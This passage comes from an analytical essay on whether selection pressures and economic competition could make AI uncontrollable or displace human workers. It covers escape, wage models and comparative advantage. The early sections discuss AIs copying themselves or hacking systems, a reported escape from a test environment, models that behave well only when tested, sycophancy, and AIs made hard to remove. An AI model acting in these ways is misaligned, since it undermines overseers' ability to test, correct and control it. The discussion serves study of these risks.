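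They also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. Farmers select cattle for milk, which doesn't make cattle better at escaping. Müller and colleagues point out that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. However, he and Friederich had earlier described a chess program as having only a narrow goal and no idea what it is, and had expected developers to have strong incentives to build AIs that understand their own situation. The chess example therefore shows that an AI can become more capable without becoming less obedient, but it is weak evidence about the most worrying AIs.

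The main dispute is about how close the danger is. Boudry considers the PNAS paper's assessment overstated, because people have controlled the reproduction of AIs throughout their history. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but say the abilities open the way to uncontrolled evolution. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay raises the July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that AIs can act well outside the limits people set for them, but it didn't involve many generations of copies passing on whatever helped them to spread, which evolution also needs. Rana and Singh (2026), in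 *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable threshold for when an AI system is evolvable enough to require controls. Without one, it is hard to say what would prove either side wrong.

Finally, they disagree about how bad an escape would be. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect attempts to destroy evolving AIs to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose one copy in a million is resistant, and each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold each time. If the survivors multiply after each clean-up, resistant copies outnumber ordinary ones by six to one after the fourth clean-up.

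Boudry accepts that escaped AIs would be hard to eliminate, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the escaped ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, whereas escaped AIs would need people only as long as people supplied their computers and electricity. The obedient AIs are a better reason for hope, provided that they are at least as capable as the ones they hunt.

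### An AI people like and an AI people cannot remove

A company that keeps an AI model because its customers like it is domesticating the model. If customers like helpful and considerate AIs, competition will produce more of them. The customers' tastes explain why the company keeps the model, and saying that the model "manipulates" customers into keeping it adds nothing to that explanation. Boudry and Friederich argue that one could equally say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by giving the dogs floppy ears.

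Hendrycks argues that an AI that is hard to remove will outlast one that is simple to switch off. A company might keep a model, for example, because it runs the payroll, other software depends on it, and nobody remembers how things worked before. Suppose companies install 100 AIs a year, of which 80 are easy to remove and 20 are hard to remove, and each year they drop 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The numbers in use level off when removals equal installations, at 80/0.3 ≈ 267 easy ones and 20/0.1 = 200 hard ones. The hard-to-remove AIs then make up 43% of those in use, although they are only 20% of those installed.

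The domestication reply applies to part of this case. Software companies often deliberately make their products hard to leave, and Boudry would blame their wish for profit, as he does with tobacco companies that make cigarettes addictive. But a model might also become hard to remove by accident and stay because nobody found it worth replacing, in which case nobody bred it for that trait. Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they favour, without intending to change it. Boudry and Friederich's reply is weakest for this kind of selection, which they mention as a halfway stage between deliberate breeding and nature.

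Two things limit the danger. The trait spreads to new models only if developers base them on the AIs that have lasted longest rather than the ones customers now prefer. Being hard to remove also doesn't guarantee survival. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but they could install another browser beside it, and eventually most did. However, it would be harder for a city to install a second AI beside the one that ran its power grid.

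### Traits that buyers cannot see

Breeders and buyers can select only for traits they can observe, so when they can't observe the trait they want, they select for whatever seems to go with it. People want truthful AIs, but as Hendrycks points out, developers in practice reward an AI for saying what human judges *believe* is true. An AI that flatters those judges may score better than one that corrects them. Boudry himself remarks that the pressure to make AIs obedient and helpful has also made them sycophantic. Sycophancy has done only mild harm so far, but it shows that domestication can produce a trait that is bad for the people doing the selecting.

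Müller and colleagues object that people will not understand how complex AIs work inside, so they will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. An AI that does a million tasks a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

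In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing genetics. That is true, but their mistakes were smaller. A badly bred dog bites a few people, whereas a company can run millions of copies of one flawed model.

It would be worse if some AIs behaved well only when people were testing them. Suppose that out of 1,000 AIs, 900 are considerate, 90 disregard people openly and 10 do so only outside tests. Testing removes the 90 and cuts the share of inconsiderate AIs from 10% to about 1%. But if weaker scruples let the remaining 10 earn 10% more copies than the considerate AIs in each generation, they will catch up in number after ln 90 / ln 1.1, or about 47 generations.

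Boudry and Friederich think the appeal to deception is close to circular, since an AI that hides its selfish aims must already have them, and selection was supposed to explain where they came from. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a scheming AI from the start, but it works less well against selection for hidden behaviour, which requires no aims. An AI might act differently in tests by accident, for example because the tests resemble its training data, and still pass. Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without intention, as it did with moths whose wing patterns fool predators. But he argues that for deception to spread, honest AIs would have to keep losing to deceptive ones for many generations, while developers retrained their models against every deception they found. In the example above, developers would have 47 generations to find one. So domestication can work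 even when breeders can't see every trait, but they have to discover hidden traits faster than those traits spread.

### Docile to whom?

Even a perfectly domesticated AI would have the traits that its *buyer* wanted. An employer wants an AI that works cheaply and follows instructions, and the employee it replaces has no say. Hendrycks defines selfishness so that an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, even without selfish intent. Boudry and Friederich use the word only for AIs that pursue their own survival whatever their designers want, which is closer to its ordinary meaning. But the worker loses her wage on either definition. As long as people control which AIs get copied and can find out what those AIs are like, the domestication reply answers the claim that competition by itself breeds selfish AIs, but it doesn't answer the economic argument.

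Livestock show how a docile population can displace others. Boudry and Friederich mention that people and their domestic animals now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth. Cattle and sheep displaced wild mammals without fighting them, because their owners found them profitable and gave them the land. Livestock have displaced people in the same way. In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted thousands of tenant farmers, largely because sheep paid better.

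## The answer that AI will stall or people will be enhanced

One answer to the whole argument is that its first premise is false, because AIs, unlike the Highland landlords' sheep, will not be more profitable than people, at least not for long or in most kinds of work. In one version, AI stops short of what people can do. In the other, AI keeps improving but people improve with it. Either would protect wages. It would also protect much of people's control, because companies and governments would still need them.

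People who expect AI to fall short make four claims. AI may never match people at most work. It may match them only after a long time. It may match them but cost more than anyone wants to pay. Or it may be good and cheap enough, while physical, legal and organisational bottlenecks keep people necessary.

### Whether AI will stop short

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith defended the claim that AI will stall in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence comes from a system so complex that no mathematics can model it well enough for a computer to imitate it. Even if they are right, software might do the same jobs without imitating human intelligence, just as aircraft fly without closely imitating birds. An employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't mind whether the software works like a lawyer's brain.

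Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, makes the narrower claim that large language models, the AIs behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and have no working model of the physical world. In 2022 he gave the example that no text would ever teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about such situations correctly. He could reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, but customers mostly pay for correct answers. Even if he is right about language models, their limits would give people no lasting protection, because AIs of a different design are also being built, including by LeCun.

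The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on over a hundred software tasks and has AIs attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, an AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

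where *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the AI's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter. If *b* = 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They do worse where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did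 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A horizon of a week does not mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. METR points out that its tasks have clear instructions and that a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The people it times are new to the project, like new hires, and someone who already knew it would be faster. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length, which the average doesn't show. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

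Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measurements with records of real work inside AI companies. AIs succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam finds that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than one doubling every four months, so the gap is growing. If it did double every four months, it would improve by a factor of 33 in about 20 months, since that takes only about five doublings.

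OpenAI's own figures show slower progress than the benchmarks do, but hardly a stall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents, AIs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

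AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a study from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR also saw nothing that would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

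Some forecasters expect AI to overtake people soon. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks AI could fully automate AI research in 2027, though he puts the chance below 50%. He would be surprised if it had not nearly happened by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development. But Naam finds that an earlier forecast, the influential 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, overestimated the length of the tasks AIs now complete in real work by a factor of more than 100.

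AIs keep doing things that sceptics had thought impossible for them, which has badly weakened the claim that AI will never match people. Matching people may still take a long time, particularly at work that needs judgment, but a delay would only postpone the problem. Even if AIs did not outperform nearly everyone at office work until 2050, a child born in 2026 would be only 24 by then. Governments would have more time to prepare, but they would still have to decide what to do.

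### Replacement without parity

An AI can take over a job while it is still much worse at it than a person. Suppose a person does a task for $60. An AI attempts it for $2, checking its work costs $10, and one attempt in five fails, after which the person does the task from scratch. Write *a* for the cost of the attempt, *c* for the cost of the check, *f* for the share of failures and *H* for the person's price. The expected cost is

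$$a+c+fH = 2+10+0.2\times 60 = 24$$

dollars, which is 60% less than the person alone would cost. The AI would still be worth trying if it failed three times out of four. Its employer breaks even only when it fails four times out of five.

In this example, people still redo a fifth of the tasks. If a person also does the checking, the employer buys $22 of human work per task, down from $60. Whether that means fewer jobs depends partly on how much more of the work customers buy once it is cheaper.

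The cost of the attempt matters much less here than the cost of checking. If the check took nearly as long as the task and cost $50, the total would be $64, and the employer would do better not to use the AI, even though its attempt costs only $2. Errors that slip past the check can have the same effect. If one task in fifty did $2,000 of damage that a person would have avoided, that would add an average of $40 per task and again bring the total to $64. So AI should replace people first where mistakes do little damage or are easy to spot, and much later in surgery or air traffic control. The AI researcher Katja Grace similarly argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that employers have a reason to avoid even a good AI if they can't verify that it is good.

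Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AIs can do real paid work, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include product animations, floor plans and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index first appeared, the best AI produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Developers have released stronger models since.

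A project done by a freelancer cost $633 on average. By a rough version of the calculation above, a client who first tried Fable 5 would save 15.8% of that, or $100, on average. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, so the attempt might cost more than it saved. An older and cheaper model, Opus 4.8, passed on 8.3% of projects, which would save $53 for at most $50 of computing. That would leave about $3 to pay for checking the work, which is far too little because a checker may have to open a 3D model and inspect its geometry. GPT-5.5, for example, delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model behind it. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, but it accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did.

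So hiring the freelancer was still the better choice on most of these projects. But an AI that cost the same $150 and failed on half the projects would save an average of $316 in freelancer fees, leaving $166 after its own cost to pay for checking its work. The index also omits physical work and work that involves dealing with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the index's tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

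The best AIs can be expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, but few employers could afford $600,000 a year for every worker. The researchers evidently thought the AI was worthwhile. When asked what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount, though the question was hypothetical. High cost is therefore an obstacle for some work, but it is a weak reason to expect a lasting human advantage, because the price of a given level of performance has usually fallen quickly.

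### Bottlenecks

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the most developed case for a slow transition. They compare AI with electricity and separate three steps, each with its own speed: researchers invent a method, companies build useful products with it, and people and organisations learn to use them. Before a hospital could replace its doctors with a model that has passed a medical exam, somebody would have to build a system that works with the hospital's records, regulators would have to approve it, and staff would have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are serious, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

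Self-driving cars fit this account well. Google began its project in 2009, but its successor Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. Most of the world still has human taxi drivers, but where driverless taxis operate, they do work that people used to do. Physical and legal obstacles delayed the cars for more than a decade but did not make human drivers permanently necessary.

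The evidence on adoption is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is evidence against slow adoption, although using a chatbot casually is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI. The economist Nick Bloom says in an Upwork press release (2026) that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives had seen little measurable impact from AI.

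There are early signs of replacement in hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely the share prices of US companies moved with the weekly use of AI agents, and compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Use of AI in general had no clear effect once Tsyvinski took agents into account, which suggests that it matters whether AI can carry out work or only help with it. The effect is small, and share prices measure exposure only indirectly. Companies whose shares move with AI might be hiring less for other reasons.

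A bottleneck can keep people valuable for a while, but it also gives companies a strong reason to remove it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are work that AI can do almost instantly and 10 are meetings, approvals and physical work that need people. AI can make the project at most ten times faster, however capable it becomes. A rival that halves the remaining ten days then finishes in half the time. Before AI, the same improvement would have shortened the project by only 5%. The more AI speeds up the other work, the more a company gains over its competitors by reducing the part that needs people.

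Some bottlenecks could survive this pressure. A law that requires a human judge binds every court in the country, and a patient may insist on a human nurse. But these protections depend on voters and customers, and a rival country may have different laws. *AI is not normal technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for reasoning that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI must resemble earlier technologies. The criticism seems fair, because electricity also spread slowly, but electric motors could not plan their own installation. AI might eventually speed up its own adoption by designing the products, retraining the staff and writing the applications to the regulator. The claim about bottlenecks is the best supported of the four, but the evidence supports delay more than permanent safety.

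### Whether people still add something to an AI

People might also keep up by using AI themselves. Grace points out that an AI should be compared with a person using the latest AI tools, who can draw on much of the same capability, rather than with an unaided person. If tools keep pace, an AI working by itself may never have an overwhelming lead, at least in large, important tasks where a person has time to consult the tools. A smaller lead would create less pressure to hand over control and would be easier for governments to offset with subsidies.

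Grace also notes that some tasks leave little room to do better. Nobody can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and forks are already about as good as they can be. This limits how much better than people AIs can be at such tasks, but an AI that only equals a person's work can still outcompete them, since it may do the work for a hundredth of the price. In contests such as lawsuits and wars, however, being slightly better than the other side nearly always helps.

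Chess was once the favourite example of teamwork between humans and computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Their skill was knowing when to trust which program. As the programs improved, overruling them helped less often. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that a person now makes a chess AI play worse, and that doctors with AI often diagnose worse than the AI alone. It gives no figures for either claim.

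Better evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually improved on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI's results when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

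A little arithmetic shows why the same reviewer can help a weak AI and harm a strong one. Suppose that an AI is right with probability *p*. The reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors, but also wrongly changes a share *w* of its correct answers. The reviewer raises accuracy only if

$$(1-p)\,r>p\,w.$$

Let *r* be 60% and *w* be 5%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer corrects 12 answers in a hundred and spoils 4, so accuracy rises to 88%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she corrects 3 and spoils nearly 5, so accuracy falls to about 93%. She is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil.

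The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used older and narrower AIs than today's, and gave people little time to learn how to work with them. Recent evidence from workplaces is more favorable to human-AI teams. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, and Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. Upwork says that freelancers who use AI earn 34% more an hour than those who don't. However, better freelancers may simply be quicker to adopt AI, and Upwork profits when companies hire freelancers. But Upwork also reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%.

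Adding a person to an AI helps when she has knowledge the AI lacks or can tell when it is wrong, and both are true of much work today. Good tools alone don't give her either advantage, because a competitor could use the same tools without paying her. People might bring a variety of viewpoints that one AI lacks, but *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that an advanced AI could get more variety by designing many different AI minds.

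### Changing people

If tools are not enough for people to compete with AIs, people might change themselves. The three methods discussed most often are connecting brains to computers, selecting or editing genes, and copying a brain into software.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly to help people keep up with AI. In 2024, a paralysed man became the first person to receive its implant and learned to move a cursor by thinking. Other experimental implants have let people who cannot speak produce 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants help patients a great deal, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a faster connection would add little, because the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second and the hard part is making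 sense of them. If the computer also interpreted the information, the person with the implant would be another human-AI team, and her employer could still question how much her brain contributed.

Genetic enhancement would improve the brain itself, but slowly. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points if scientists could predict the genetic part of intelligence perfectly. A 2019 study led by Ehud Karavani put the gain at about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors then available. Repeated selection in the laboratory might achieve far more, but a child would still take some 20 years to grow up. If METR's horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 60 times in those years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even ten doublings would multiply them by about a thousand.

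Brain emulation is the only one of the three that could plausibly match the advantages of software. It means scanning a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, working out how each kind of cell behaves, and running the result as a program. If this worked, the program would think as the original person did. It would run faster on faster computers, and its owner could copy it. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not by itself show how the cells behave. In 2014 Bostrom did not expect human emulation to succeed within fifteen years. AI is likely to arrive first unless its progress stalls for a long time or AIs themselves work out how to emulate brains.

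Emulation would not save most people's wages even then. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by emulations, which he calls "ems". Because anyone can copy an em cheaply, companies copy the few hundred people best suited to the work, and competition drives an em's wages down towards the cost of running it. Although the ems remember human childhoods, nearly everyone alive when the em economy begins loses their wages, as they might to AIs, and has to live on what they own.

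Even if enhancement lets someone compete with AIs, the enhanced person may not be the same one who wanted to be protected. Someone who takes a drug that improves her memory is clearly still herself. An emulation of her brain that remembers her life, loves her children and runs a thousand times faster may also be her, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether a copy is the same person. Competition would also push her to keep changing. If each of 20 successive upgrades kept 95% of what she valued about herself, only 36% would be left at the end, even though no single step had seemed very large. Bostrom worried in 2004 that uploaded minds might do better if they gave up play, friendship and anything else that didn't help them compete.

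Whether such a descendant would matter morally is a separate question from whether the original person has kept her place. She has kept it if she chose the changes, would choose them again, and could have stopped. Under free competition the last condition is the hardest to meet, because anyone who stops upgrading falls behind those who continue. People who refused all enhancement would be in the position of the foragers whose neighbours took up farming, whether their competitors were AIs or enhanced humans.

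## The answer that human work will keep its price

Several economists argue that even people who refuse every enhancement might earn a good living among superior AIs. They grant that AIs could become better than people at every task, but deny that replacing people at every task would therefore be profitable. If they are right, the second premise is false for at least some work, and people could keep earning enough to live on without owning much.

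### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economists' main argument is about opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by spending an hour on one thing instead of the best alternative. A person has a comparative advantage in whatever she can produce at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if they are better at it. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson 2026) gives the example of two growers, Adam and Betty. Adam has a new technology and is better at growing everything, so he can stand for an AI and Betty for a person.

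| | Carrots in a day | Bananas in a day | Carrots given up for one banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Betty | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Betty should grow bananas, although Adam can grow four times as many. If a banana trades for three carrots, she can trade her five bananas for 15 carrots, and she could have grown only 10. Adam also gains, because he gets a banana for three carrots instead of giving up four to grow it himself. His new technology made him ten times better at growing both crops, but it doesn't change what either of them should grow. Before he had it, he could grow only 8 carrots or 2 bananas a day, so he also gave up four carrots for each banana he grew.

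The table also shows the most Betty can earn. Adam will never pay more than four carrots for a banana, so she can earn at most 20 carrots for the five bananas she grows in a day. Adam could grow those bananas himself in a quarter of a day, and 20 carrots is a quarter of the 80 he could grow in a full day. The same limit applies to any job. If an AI does in six minutes what a person does in an hour, nobody will pay the person more for that hour than a tenth of the price of an AI-hour. The person can earn at most $100 an hour if an AI-hour costs $1,000, and at most ten cents if it costs $1.

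In general, let *c* be the price of an AI-hour, and let *L*(*j*) and *A*(*j*) be what a person and an AI produce in an hour at task *j*. Hendrickson points out that an employer prefers the person when her wage *w* satisfies *w*/*L*(*j*) < *c*/*A*(*j*). The highest wage she can get is therefore set by the task at which she is least outclassed:

$$w\le c\,\max_j\frac{L(j)}{A(j)}.$$

Trade guarantees her some wage, but she can live on it only if this ceiling is at least the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that pays for the food, housing and energy she needs. If the subsistence wage is $10 an hour and she is a tenth as fast as the AI, an hour of the AI's work must cost at least $100. Even then, competition from other workers may keep her wage below the ceiling.

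Ten cents an hour could still be enough if cheap AI work made everything else cheap as well. Suppose she works eight hours a day, which earns her at most the price of 0.8 AI-hours. Her necessities for the day take 0.2 AI-hours of work to produce, plus $6 worth of land and energy. She can live on her wage if

$$0.8\,c\ge 0.2\,c+6,$$

which means that an AI-hour must cost at least $10. At $1,000 she earns up to $800 a day and needs $206. At $1 she earns 80 cents and needs $6.20. If her necessities took only work to produce, *c* would cancel out and she could afford them at any price. Cheap AI is therefore a threat to her mainly when it becomes cheap *compared with land and energy*.

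### What could keep AI work expensive

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in 2024 and restated it in 2026, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. But he would probably not hire one if he could make a copy of himself for less than the secretary's salary.

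Smith's restatement deals with this problem. He says that people *may* keep plentiful, well-paid jobs, but only if there are limits that apply to AIs and not to people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He thinks that without such limits, the greater economic danger is that AI takes the land and energy people need, not that it takes every job. He therefore favours some legal restriction on data centres.

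Computing power is scarce now. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> calculations a second, and a human brain between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. By that measure, all those computers could do the work of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is very rough, since nobody knows how much computing most jobs need. A shortage also encourages people to build more computers. If the price of an AI-hour halved every two years, it would fall from $1,000 to about $1 in 20 years.

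Hendrickson expects prices to protect people's jobs. As AIs improve, employers want more computing and fewer workers, so wages fall relative to the price of computing until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. He also expects a richer society to invent new products and divide work into narrower tasks, some of which people would do. But falling wages protect jobs at the expense of workers' pay, and he acknowledges that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone ended up at subsistence. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people could keep a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

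The stronger part of Smith's answer is that new tasks appear for people to do. "Dance therapist", for example, was not a job in 1950. Smith points out that despite decades of automation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, adjusted for inflation. But AGI could do the new jobs too, so they would raise the ceiling on human wages only if people happened to be less far behind AGI at them than at the old ones.

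### The cost of employing somebody

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman replied to Smith that the idea relies on simplifying assumptions that break down under strong AI. One common assumption is that employing a person costs nothing beyond her wage. In practice, somebody has to explain the work to her, wait for her to do it, check it and fix her mistakes. If an AI needs seven minutes for this and could have done the work itself in six, no wage is low enough to make her worth hiring, whatever an hour of the AI's time costs.

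On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud compared people in such an economy to 12-year-olds, whom employers don't want even for a dollar an hour. He expects that hiring a human surgeon would come to seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that companies would redesign their factories and offices around AIs, which might work so fast that involving a person would slow them down.

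The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds. The law now forbids most child labour, but before it did, cotton mills employed many children because the work was simple and supervising them cost little. People might likewise keep jobs they can do separately from AIs, such as cleaning a house, where nobody has to wait for them. But a minimum wage could end even these jobs once the ceiling on wages fell below it.

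### How wages fall in two models

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages on the way to full automation. It divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the easier tasks first and can do more tasks every year. The tasks complement one another, so being very good at some doesn't make up for neglecting the rest. Automation takes tasks away from people, while investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which happens faster.

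In Korinek and Suh's numerical version, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start, and workers receive 66% of all income. The table shows what their equations imply if automation continues but nobody adds machines. Output and wages both start at 100.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77 | 96 | 82% |
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 66% |
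| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Automation raises wages at first and later lowers them. Wages are lowest when machines can do 82% of tasks, even though the other 18% still require people. By then so many workers have moved into those remaining tasks that one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. People can therefore lose most of their wages long before AI can do everything.

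With investment, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth in output eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, automation advances quickly at first and then slowly through a long list of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

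With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest if the human share of tasks shrinks by 9% a year, and they eventually collapse if it shrinks by more than 18%. These numbers are only illustrative. The assumption about whether human work has a maximum difficulty matters more. If there are always enough tasks too hard for machines, wages can rise for ever, but then AI never becomes AGI. Wages could also recover after full automation if AIs sped up research enough to make all work more productive, although labour's share of income would still fall.

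Restrepo's model assumes AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work, given enough computing. It also assumes that the supply of computing is limited at any moment but grows without end. A worker's wage can then never exceed the value of the computing needed to replace her at the hardest task she can do. This is the six-minute rule with computing in place of AI-hours.

He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AIs eventually take part in all of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the ceiling, because otherwise it would be worth automating. Such work may therefore provide steady jobs without rising pay.

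Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this model even though wages do not. If eight billion brains each do the equivalent of 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, people together provide 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Once computers provide as much, labour's share is at most a half, and after computing power doubles ten more times, it is at most a thousandth. Restrepo says that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas after AGI they "would not be missed". So even workers who still earned a wage could no longer protect their control over institutions by striking.

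Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn more. But in Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose 64% of their wage. The two results are compatible because the models start from different economies. Restrepo's starts with no computing and with labour as the only input. Korinek and Suh's workers already have machines that make them more productive, and their wage eventually falls to what it would be if machines could do nothing. Restrepo's result therefore guarantees only that workers will earn as much as people without machines, which is less than a modern wage.

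### Competition for land and energy

The zone without AI would also need land. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production relies on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less optimistic. His argument uses a standard formula for output *Y*, which can be written as

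$$Y=T\,L^{a}K^{b}N^{d},\qquad a+b+d=1,$$

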